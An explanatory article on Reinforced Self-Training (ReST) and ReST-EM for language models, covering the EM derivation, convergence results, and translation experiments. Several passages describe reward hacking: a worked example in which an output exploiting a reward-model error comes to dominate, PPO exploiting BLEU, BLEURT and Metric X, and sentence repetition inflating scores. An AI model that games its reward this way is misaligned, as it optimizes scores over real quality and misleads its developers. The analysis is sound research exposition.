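# Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) and its expectation-maximization interpretation

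## How ReST and ReST-EM sample, filter and fine-tune

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) trains a language model on its own outputs. The model writes many candidate outputs for each prompt, a scoring function grades them, and the model trains on the ones with high grades. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (August 2023) and applied it to machine translation. In *Beyond Human Data* (December 2023), a second Google DeepMind group, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, simplified it for mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right. They named their version ReST-EM after expectation-maximization, the statistical algorithm they derived it from.

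### Policies, rewards and the cost of online training

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output $y$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

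Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $T$ for the number of tokens in the output. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a language model is a policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished output as the trajectory.

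The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with target outputs and adjust $\theta$ to minimize the negative log-likelihood $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the dataset, which makes the targets more probable. Gulcehre and colleagues use the reinforcement learning name for this, behavioral cloning (BC). BC gives every target equal weight, so a mediocre translation in the dataset influences the model as much as an excellent one.

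A reward model supplies the missing measure of quality. It is a second network, trained on human ratings or rankings of outputs, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to use one, a three-step pipeline called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The steps are, in order, supervised fine-tuning, training the reward model, and reinforcement learning against its scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

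PPO is an online method, meaning it repeatedly samples outputs from the latest policy, scores them and updates the policy. For large models in 2023, this took a lot of memory and time. According to *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), PPO typically needs four models loaded at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy that shows how far the policy has drifted, the reward model, and a critic that predicts future reward. Sampling is also slow because the model generates one token at a time. In the setup of Yao and colleagues, generation accounted for only about a fifth of the computation, but the model had to run once for each of 256 new tokens, while a training update processed the whole sequence in a few passes. *OpenRLHF* (2024) put generation at 80% of PPO training time for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) skipped full-parameter PPO, citing its "extreme cost".

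Online training has since become a standard method for reasoning tasks, mostly in the form of GRPO (Chaudhry, 2026, *Is it RL or Data?*), which has no critic and compares each output with others for the same prompt. In 2023 the obvious alternative that needed less compute was offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and never samples during training, but the dataset limits what the policy can learn. ReST falls between the two, and Gulcehre and colleagues class it as "growing batch" reinforcement learning. It samples a large dataset, trains on it for a long time, and only then samples another.

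### ReST: one Grow step, several Improve steps

ReST starts from a policy that was fine-tuned with supervised learning on a human dataset $\mathcal{D}$, in this case source sentences with human translations.

In the Grow step, the current policy produces many outputs for each prompt in $\mathcal{D}$. Gulcehre and colleagues drew 100 translations per sentence for a small German–English dataset, 25 for a Chinese–English dataset about a hundred times larger, and 1,000 for an internal English–Chinese one. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most probable tokens, because it tended to give a broad range of rewards. Filtering by reward only works if the candidates' scores differ. They then added the original human pairs to the samples to keep later policies from diverging, which produced the dataset $\mathcal{D}_g$. With 100 samples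 for every human translation, the human translations make up about 1% of the mixture if each pair counts once.

The reward model scores each pair, and the scores go into storage next to the text. A filter then turns each score into a yes or a no. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$F(x, y; \tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(x,y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the policy trains by minimizing the filtered loss

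$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_g}\left[\, F(x,y;\tau)\; \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) \,\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ can come from any of several offline reinforcement learning algorithms, but the default is the negative log-likelihood. With that choice, the Improve step is supervised fine-tuning on the examples that pass the filter, and the reward affects training only through the filter. At a threshold of 0.8, translations scoring 0.81 and 0.99 get equal weight, while one scoring 0.79 is excluded. The loss has no term that pushes down the probability of rejected outputs. Human translations have to clear the same threshold as the samples.

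Unlike a plain sample-and-filter loop, ReST repeats the Improve step on the same dataset with a stricter filter each time. Gulcehre and colleagues scaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 and took thresholds from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, where 0.0 means training on the full dataset. Runs with fewer steps left out the lowest values.

Suppose five translations of one sentence score 0.62, 0.74, 0.86, 0.93 and 0.97. The Improve step with a threshold of 0.7 trains on four of them, the step at 0.8 on three, the step at 0.9 on two and the step at 0.95 on one. At 0.99 the sentence drops out of training. As the threshold rises, quality as measured by the reward model rises too, but the amount of data shrinks. Because language models overfit small datasets quickly, each Improve step continues from the previous step's policy at a lower learning rate. Each step ran for 500,000 updates,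 after which the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best reward score. Only the policy from the last Improve step goes on to the next Grow step.

The algorithm also requires the first threshold to be above the average reward in $\mathcal{D}_g$. If every example in the training set scores above the old average, a policy that imitates the set well should too. But with a single threshold for all prompts, hard sentences may have no translation above it, so part of the rise in the average can come from easier sentences rather than better translations. Gulcehre and colleagues recognized that hard sentences could end up with no training data, and they also tried thresholds that vary by sentence, such as a percentile of the scores of that sentence's candidates.

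One sampled dataset can serve all these steps because a stored translation's score does not depend on the policy being trained. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 takes one comparison per stored score, whereas a fresh dataset would require generating and scoring every translation again, 16 million in the German–English case. A single round of sampling and scoring can therefore supply as many as five rounds of fine-tuning. Because sampling and training don't need to run at the same time, researchers can also check the filtered data for outputs that exploit the reward model before training on it.

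The drawback is that after the first Improve step, the policy learns from samples of an older version of itself, which Zhao and colleagues would class as off-policy learning. Even if the improved policy could now write better translations than any in $\mathcal{D}_g$, training would not use them until the next Grow step. Reward errors also persist between Grow steps. A bad translation with an inflated score of 0.96 passes every threshold up to 0.95, and its share of the training data grows as the rising threshold removes good translations with accurate scores.

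### ReST-EM: checked answers and a fresh start each round

ReST-EM keeps the alternation but has only one Improve step per round. In the Generate step (the counterpart of Grow), Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for each introductory problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks. The prompt included a few worked examples. A program then compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and assigned a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The Improve step maximizes

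$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the dataset from round $i$ and $p_\theta$ is the policy. This is ReST's filtered loss with the sign reversed and the checked answer in place of the filter. It again amounts to supervised fine-tuning, now on the correct solutions.

ReST-EM drops the rising thresholds because its rewards are binary. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 accepts the same solutions, so a second Improve step with a stricter filter would train on the same data as the first.

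Singh and colleagues also left the human-written solutions out of the training set, arguing that such solutions are not always the best ones to learn from and may be hard to obtain. People still wrote the problems, the answer keys and test cases that define the reward, and the examples in the prompt.

The remaining change is that ReST-EM fine-tunes the original pretrained model in every round, whereas ReST continues from its latest policy. ReST-EM trains on the newest dataset and uses the resulting model to generate the next one, so only the solutions carry progress from round to round. Restarting is meant to limit drift. A model trained on mathematics for several rounds may lose abilities that the mathematics data do not exercise, and restarting prevents those losses from accumulating. Current systems also restart from the pretrained model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model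 for agents in the physical world, describes sampling four lines of reasoning per query from a policy that reinforcement learning had already improved, filtering them partly by a reward threshold, and training the clean pretrained checkpoint on the roughly one million remaining examples.

Singh and colleagues also allowed at most 10 solutions per problem into ReST-EM's training set, because a correctness filter favors easy problems. With 32 samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, while one that it solves 5% of the time yields one or two. The cap reduces this ratio from around 18:1 to around 6:1. In Chaudhry's 2026 experiment, which used a similar filter without a cap, about a third of the problems were hard for the model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that the filter kept. The cap cannot help with a problem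 that has no correct samples, which contributes nothing in that round.

### Related methods

Sampling outputs, filtering them and fine-tuning on those that remain is an old idea with many names. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as rejection sampling and says it is widely used but has no canonical implementation. The versions closest to ReST differ in where the better outputs come from and in which model they train.

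ReST descends from expert iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to play the board game Hex by having it imitate a slower tree search, then used the improved network to guide the next search. The search produced better targets than the network's own play. ReST has no search, so it has to get better targets by selecting among ordinary samples from the model.

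*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. The model generates one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. When the answer is wrong, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. Successful second attempts enter the training set without the hint, so the model can also learn from problems it could not solve unaided. Singh and colleagues decided against hints because, in preliminary experiments, hints led to many more false positives, meaning right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

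Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), resembles one round of ReST-EM but keeps the human solutions. It also removes near-duplicates by keeping one solution for each distinct list of equations. Chaudhry describes ReST and ReST-EM as RFT repeated with fresh samples, which is accurate for ReST-EM but omits ReST's repeated Improve steps.

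Dong and colleagues' RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) works on small batches of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ samples for each. Because it ranks samples within each prompt, the scale of the reward does not matter and every prompt contributes a sample. If all of a prompt's samples are bad, RAFT still keeps the best of them, which ReST's absolute threshold would reject.

| Method | New outputs | What enters training | Model trained in each round | Rounds |
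|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Tree search guided by the current network | Moves the search prefers | New network, from scratch | Many |
| STaR | One per problem, plus a retry with a hint | Solutions with the correct answer | Original pretrained model | Until performance levels off |
| RAFT | $K$ per prompt, in small batches | Best-scoring sample for each prompt | Current model | Until the reward converges |
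| RFT | Up to 100 per problem | Correct, distinct solutions and human ones | Pretrained model | One |
| ReST | 25 to 1,000 per sentence | Samples and human outputs above a rising threshold | Latest policy | One or two Grow steps, each with several Improve steps |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 per problem | Correct samples, at most 10 per problem | Original pretrained model | A few |

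## The loop as expectation-maximization and what the theory guarantees

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between an E-step, which uses the current model to compute the probability of each possible value of the hidden data, and an M-step, which refits the model to those probabilities. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) applied EM to learning from rewards. They studied Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure, which does not use stochastic gradient ascent. By mapping the procedure to EM, they showed that under certain conditions it raises the average reward even when it changes the parameters a lot. ReST and ReST-EM also change the policy a lot between rounds of sampling, and Singh and colleagues built their derivation on this earlier work.

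### From a reward to a bound

The derivation starts by turning "gets a high reward" into an event with a probability. Singh and colleagues define a binary optimality variable $O$ with

$$p(O=1 \mid x,y) \propto f(r(x,y))$$

where $f$ is any function that is never negative and never decreases as the reward rises. For a checked answer, $f(r)=r$ will do, and $O=1$ means that the output passed the check. The goal is to maximize the log-probability that the policy succeeds on a prompt:

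$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(O=1 \mid x,y)$$

The hidden data here is the output $y$, because the goal specifies success but not which output should achieve it. The sum runs over every possible text, which makes it impractical to compute, so EM works with a lower bound. Take any distribution $q(y \mid x)$ over outputs, multiply and divide by it inside the sum, and apply Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms):

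$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(O=1 \mid x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] =: L(\theta, q)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ lies from the policy, and it is zero only when they match.

The E-step holds the policy fixed at its current parameters $\theta^t$ and chooses the $q$ that maximizes the bound:

$$q^{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(O=1 \mid x,y)\; p_{\theta^t}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta^t}(O=1 \mid x)}$$

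The distribution $q^{t+1}$ is the current policy reweighted by success. When each answer is checked as right or wrong, $q^{t+1}$ is the policy conditioned on the answer being correct, so sampling solutions and discarding the wrong ones draws from exactly this distribution. The M-step then holds $q^{t+1}$ fixed and maximizes $\sum_y q^{t+1}(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is weighted supervised fine-tuning.

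Neither step can lower the bound:

$$L(\theta^{t+1}, q^{t+1}) \ge L(\theta^{t}, q^{t+1}) \ge L(\theta^{t}, q^{t})$$

The bound never falls, and after an E-step it equals the log-probability of success, so that probability cannot fall either. With many prompts, the guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so the policy can still get worse on some of them.

The guarantee only covers success as the reward defines it. If a reward model overrates a bad translation, EM guarantees progress towards more such translations. The proof also assumes that both steps are exact. In practice, the E-step approximates the full distribution with a few dozen samples per prompt, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that training on a finite pool can overfit to it. The M-step is also inexact. It minimizes $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_\theta]$. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine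 Learning* (2026), a model that cannot match $q$ exactly spreads its probability over all the sampled successes and may also put some on failures. KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which avoids failures but may drop some successful solutions.

The inequalities still hold if the M-step stops before reaching the maximum, as long as the new policy scores at least as high on the bound as the old one. ReST continues from its latest policy, so it starts at the old score. ReST-EM restarts from the pretrained model, which may score lower, so fine-tuning has to reach at least the old score before the guarantee applies.

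### ReST's thresholds as choices of $f$

Singh and colleagues interpret each Improve step in ReST as an M-step with $f(r)=1$ when $r>\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The objective is then the log-probability that the policy's output scores above $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ changes $f$ and therefore the objective, so the chain of inequalities doesn't carry over from one threshold to the next.

With exact fitting this does no harm. Every output that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.7, so filtering at 0.7 and then at 0.8 leaves the same distribution as filtering at 0.8 straight away. An appendix by Gulcehre and colleagues describes ReST with unlimited data in these terms. If $\alpha$ is the share of sampled outputs in the mixture and $p$ the distribution of the human data, the Improve step with threshold $\tau$ fits the policy to

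$$\pi^{\tau}(x,y) \propto \left\{(1-\alpha)\,p(x,y) + \alpha\,\pi_{\theta_k}(x,y)\right\}\,\mathbb{1}\left[R(x,y)>\tau\right]$$

where $\theta_k$ are the parameters at the last Grow step. The earlier thresholds do not appear in the formula, so under exact fitting only the last one matters. It follows that any benefit from raising the threshold gradually must come from limited data and imperfect training.

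### Two examples with exact fitting

Suppose that for one problem the policy produces a right answer with sound reasoning 10% of the time, a right answer with flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 80% of the time. The check accepts both kinds of right answer. One round of EM removes the wrong answers and rescales the rest:

$$(0.10,\ 0.10,\ 0.80) \;\to\; (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

The pass rate has risen from 20% to 100%, but half of the accepted solutions are still flawed. A second round changes nothing, because every output now gets the same reward.

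In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a general result that explains the even split. Among all distributions that contain only accepted outputs, rejection sampling gives the one closest to the current policy in KL divergence. Changing the ratio of sound to flawed solutions would increase the distance without increasing the reward. For binary rewards, they describe the loop as two alternating projections that both minimize $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\pi]$. The E-step holds the policy $\pi$ fixed and finds the closest distribution $q$ that contains only accepted outputs. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and finds the closest policy that the model can represent. If the representable policies form an exponential family and include a perfect policy, the loop converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting one, even with inexact M-steps, provided their errors have a finite sum. They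 note that neural networks do not generally form such a family, so a real model may not reach that policy.

Their experiments suggest that the tendency to stay close holds in practice. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model that trained online on its own correct answers kept its earlier abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO, while fine-tuning on another model's answers caused more forgetting. They did not test methods that, like ReST, sample from the policy only occasionally.

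If one exact round achieves the full gain, later rounds can help only because real rounds are not exact. Later rounds gain from finite sampling, imperfect fitting and transfer between prompts. For example, a problem with a pass rate of 1% has a 72% chance of yielding no correct solution in 32 samples. If training on other problems raises its pass rate to 5%, that chance drops to 19%, and the next round can probably include it.

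Graded rewards behave differently, because the weights keep acting round after round. Suppose a reward model scores three possible outputs for a prompt. A good one has a probability of 0.50 and a reward of 0.8. A poor one has a probability of 0.49 and a reward of 0.4. The third, with a probability of 0.01, is a bad output that exploits an error in the reward model and gets 1.0. With $f(r)=r$, each round multiplies every probability by the reward and rescales:

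| Rounds | Good output | Exploit | Poor output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 49.0% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 66.0% | 1.7% | 32.3% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 86.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 91.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 84.2% | 15.7% | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| 18 | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| 30 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.99 |

The good output peaks near 92% after five or six rounds, and the exploit overtakes it at round 18. The average reward rises in every round, as the theory guarantees, and does not reveal the turning point. Early on, the loop mostly replaces poor outputs with good ones. Once the poor ones are nearly gone, it can raise the reward only by replacing good outputs with the exploit.

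A threshold can do better or worse than the weights. A threshold of 0.7 keeps both the good output and the exploit, so one round gives 98% good outputs and further rounds change nothing. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the exploit, and the policy collapses to it immediately. ReST's rule for choosing the first threshold would allow either, since both are above the initial average reward of 0.61. Finite sampling offers some accidental protection, because an output that has a 1% probability will be missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time.

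### Pass rate or log pass rate

With a checked answer, $p_\theta(O=1 \mid x)$ is the pass rate. The EM derivation therefore maximizes the average log pass rate over prompts, while ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate itself. On a single prompt the two have the same optimum, but with many prompts they weight improvements differently:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

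Raising the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% adds as much to the log objective as raising it from 50% to 100% on an easier one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second improvement adds fifty times as much to the objective as the first.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace the difference to one division. Draw $M$ samples for a prompt and add up the gradients of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the correct ones. Dividing by $M$ gives REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which follows the pass rate. Dividing by the number of correct samples gives rejection sampling, which follows

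$$h_M(p) = \log p + H_M + \sum_{r=M+1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^r}{r}$$

where $H_M = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M$ is a constant. The last sum shrinks as $M$ grows, leaving the logarithm. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, approximately follows $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, expand the logarithm in terms of pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct:

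$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{pass@}k$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ samples fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. Dividing by the number of successes among $N$ samples keeps the first $N$ terms, so drawing more samples changes the objective as well as reducing noise. Each prompt then has weight $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. With 32 samples, a prompt with a 5% pass rate gets a weight of about 16, and one with a 90% pass rate gets about 1.1.

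ReST-EM's Improve step leaves out the per-prompt division, so it does not quite follow the log objective. It counts every correct solution equally, so each prompt contributes in proportion to its pass rate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, describe this as an implicit weighting by accuracy that biases training towards easier questions. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) argues that drawing the same number of samples for every prompt approximates the true E-step too coarsely.

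Leaving out the division changes what the guarantee is about, but a guarantee remains. For any positive $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Setting $u$ to the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, multiplying by the reward and averaging gives

$$J(\theta) - J(\theta^t) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^t}}\left[r(x,y)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta^t}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

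where $J$ is the average pass rate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same inequality to show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Any policy that makes the correct solutions more likely, on this average, also raises the average pass rate on the training prompts. Without the division, then, ReST-EM pursues the ordinary objective, and the result is close in form to Dayan and Hinton's guarantee about the mean return.

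The cap of 10 solutions per problem partly restores the effect of the logarithm in ReST-EM. With 32 samples, problems with a pass rate above about 31% usually reach the cap and so contribute equally, as they would with the division. Below that rate, a problem's contribution still grows with its pass rate.

Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better objective. Tajwar and colleagues consider it the principled choice because it corresponds to maximum likelihood, the standard criterion in supervised learning. Davis and Recht had already argued that this interpretation holds naturally only when a question has a single correct answer, and wrote that they "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity". A flexible enough model would reach a 100% pass rate on every prompt if fully optimized under any of these objectives.

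Real training stops well short of that, and experiments under those conditions favor the logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and their method matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight settings, it also improved pass@$k$ over both the original model and the GRPO version. In a smaller test with up to 50 passes over a fixed dataset, their method improved more slowly at first but overtook the others after about 30 passes. These experiments were online, so they support giving hard problems more weight but do not measure how much ReST-EM loses by giving them less.

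### What many rounds converge to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when the loop runs indefinitely. In their model, a generator produces $K$ candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next generator trains on the picks. With very many candidates, a round becomes

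$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

where $x$ now stands for an output. This is an exact EM round with $f(r)=e^{r}$. For any $K$, if $r_*$ is the highest reward the initial model can reach, the expected value of $e^{r}$ grows by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\left[e^{r}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

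Selection only works when outputs differ in reward, and repeated selection drives the variance in reward to zero. If the initial model gives the highest-reward outputs any probability, the policy converges to the initial model restricted to those outputs. In the three-output example, the only such output is the exploit. In the binary example, the highest-reward outputs are all the accepted solutions, both sound and flawed, and the policy converges in one round.

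The formula for many candidates also connects the number of rounds to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$ gives a policy proportional to $p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, while $t$ rounds of the loop give $p_0\,e^{tr}$, so $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Each extra round weakens the penalty for leaving the initial model, so stopping early acts as regularization. The three-output example fits the same formula with $\log r$ as the reward. Its best policy comes at round five or six, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of just under 0.2.

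Mixing in reference data limits the drift. Suppose each round trains on $\lambda$ parts of picked outputs to one part of data from a fixed reference distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is also the starting point. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting value, and that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le -\log\left(1-\lambda(K-1)\right) \quad\text{if}\quad \lambda < \frac{1}{K-1}$$

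The condition requires picked outputs to make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per pick. With four candidates, that is under a quarter.

They illustrated the results by retraining an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using a classifier's output as the reward. When the reward was the probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, the class proportions still became uneven, although the reward was not tied to any particular class. Adding real images at $\lambda = 1/2$ kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then leveled off.

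Later theory relaxes the assumption of a single fixed reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence results to noisy and varying preferences. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, selecting with several reward functions can keep the policy spread over competing kinds of high-reward output.

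ReST resembles the stabilized version of the loop because it adds human translations to its samples, but the drift bound does not cover it. The human translations made up about 1% of the mixture in the German–English experiment, far too little to meet a condition like the one above. More importantly, ReST filters them with the same threshold as the samples. The reference distribution in the theorem stays fixed, whereas this filtering narrows ReST's human data towards the translations the reward model scores highest. If the human translation in the three-output example scored 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 would remove both it and the good sample, leaving nothing to counteract the exploit.

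ReST-EM trains on no human solutions, so it corresponds to the version without reference data. Restarting from the pretrained model each round makes no difference if fitting is exact, because the best fit to a dataset does not depend on where training began. In practice fitting is incomplete, so restarting keeps the model's parameters within one fine-tuning run of the original. But the samples come from the latest policy and carry the effects of all earlier filtering. If a flawed way of reaching right answers becomes more common in the first two rounds, the restarted model learns it from the third dataset. To get the stabilizing effect that Ferbach and colleagues prove, ReST-EM would have to mix unfiltered samples from the original model into every round.

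## Experiments that filter by a learned reward model

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST in 2023 on three translation datasets: the public benchmarks IWSLT 2014 (German to English) and WMT 2020 (Chinese to English), and the internal dataset Web Domain (English to Chinese). Metric X, a network trained on human ratings of translations, scored the policy's candidate translations. They used a version that takes the source sentence and the candidate but no human reference translation, so it can rate a candidate above the human translation. They acknowledged that a scorer without a reference is easier to exploit.

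### Translation rewards

The main measure was the average Metric X score, on a scale of 0 to 100, of a policy's translations of held-out sentences. The IWSLT results were:

| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human translations | 70.9 | – |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
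| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO (online reinforcement learning) | 71.6 | 24 million |

Training on the unfiltered mixture added 1.0 point. Four Improve steps on the same samples added another 5.9 points, so most of the first round's gain came from filtering. The reward rose with each Improve step on all three datasets. A second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on Web Domain. Thresholds that varied by sentence gave results similar to a single global threshold, and raising them beyond the 90th percentile of each sentence's candidates added little.

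Gulcehre and colleagues also replaced the supervised loss in the Improve step with three offline reinforcement learning losses: offline actor-critic, GOLD and B-VMPO. Training with the supervised loss gave the highest reward. The researchers suggest that value functions, which predict future reward and are used by some of these methods, are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end of a sentence.

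Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward, further increased the reward of every policy. The best ReST policy needed fewer than 10 samples to match the supervised policy with 200. With 200 samples, ReST after three Improve steps reached the maximum possible reward and outscored the human translations. Metric X was used both to select and to score these outputs, so the result does not show that readers would prefer them to the human translations.

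### The comparison with PPO

PPO scored about as well as ReST without filtering. Gulcehre and colleagues say the two methods had similar amounts of training data, but PPO drew 50% more distinct samples than ReST with one Grow step and 25% fewer than ReST with two. The closer match is ReST with one Grow step, which scored 6.2 points higher than PPO with fewer samples. Some of that lead may come from training more on each sample, since ReST's four Improve steps of 500,000 updates each total two million.

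PPO also lost nearly 8 points of BLEU on the validation set, while ReST's BLEU did not change. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, so PPO's wording had moved well away from the references. Gulcehre and colleagues took this as a sign of possible reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a policy that had found a good exploit should earn a high reward, and this one gained only 0.7 points over the supervised policy. A badly tuned PPO run could also combine a flat reward with a falling BLEU score. In other experiments, with BLEU and the learned metric BLEURT, Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that PPO quickly learned to exploit the weaknesses of both, but they give no figures.

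### What human raters preferred

In the human evaluation, raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised policy and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the supervised policy by a significant margin, but the variants with the highest rewards did not get the highest human scores. One Grow step was best by human ratings, even though a second raised the reward further. The variant with the B-VMPO loss did well with raters, although it had earned lower rewards than those with the supervised loss.

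Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as Grow and Improve steps move the policy away from the range of translations the reward model was trained on. They had already found errors when testing the reward model on hand-made cases such as shuffled and repeated sentences. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's score, whatever its original quality. Scores also varied widely among translations that humans rated 3 or lower, probably because the reward model's training data consisted mostly of good translations.

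High variance in the reward model's scores for poor translations matters because a threshold keeps the ones it scores too high. For example, suppose that poor translations' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Practically none would pass a threshold of 0.9 if the standard deviation were 0.05, but about 2.3% would if it were 0.2.

The experiments had few safeguards against such errors, because Metric X filtered the training data, chose the best checkpoint in each Improve step and measured the final result. Testing on held-out sentences can reveal whether a policy has memorized its training sentences, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the scorer. If repetition raises the score on training sentences, it will probably raise it on new sentences too.

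These results only partly support the paper's claim that offline methods are less prone to reward hacking. The claim is plausible because between Grow steps the policy learns only from stored samples, so it cannot keep searching for outputs with higher scores. But each new Grow step lifts that restriction, and additional Grow steps raised the reward without pleasing raters. ReST's stable BLEU score did not reveal this problem, so stable BLEU is weak evidence that a method avoids exploiting its reward. The raters compared ReST only with the supervised policy, so we don't know whether they would have preferred it to PPO.

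### Measuring overoptimization

ReST's second Grow step fits a known pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model assigns, but human-judged quality improves only at first and then often declines.

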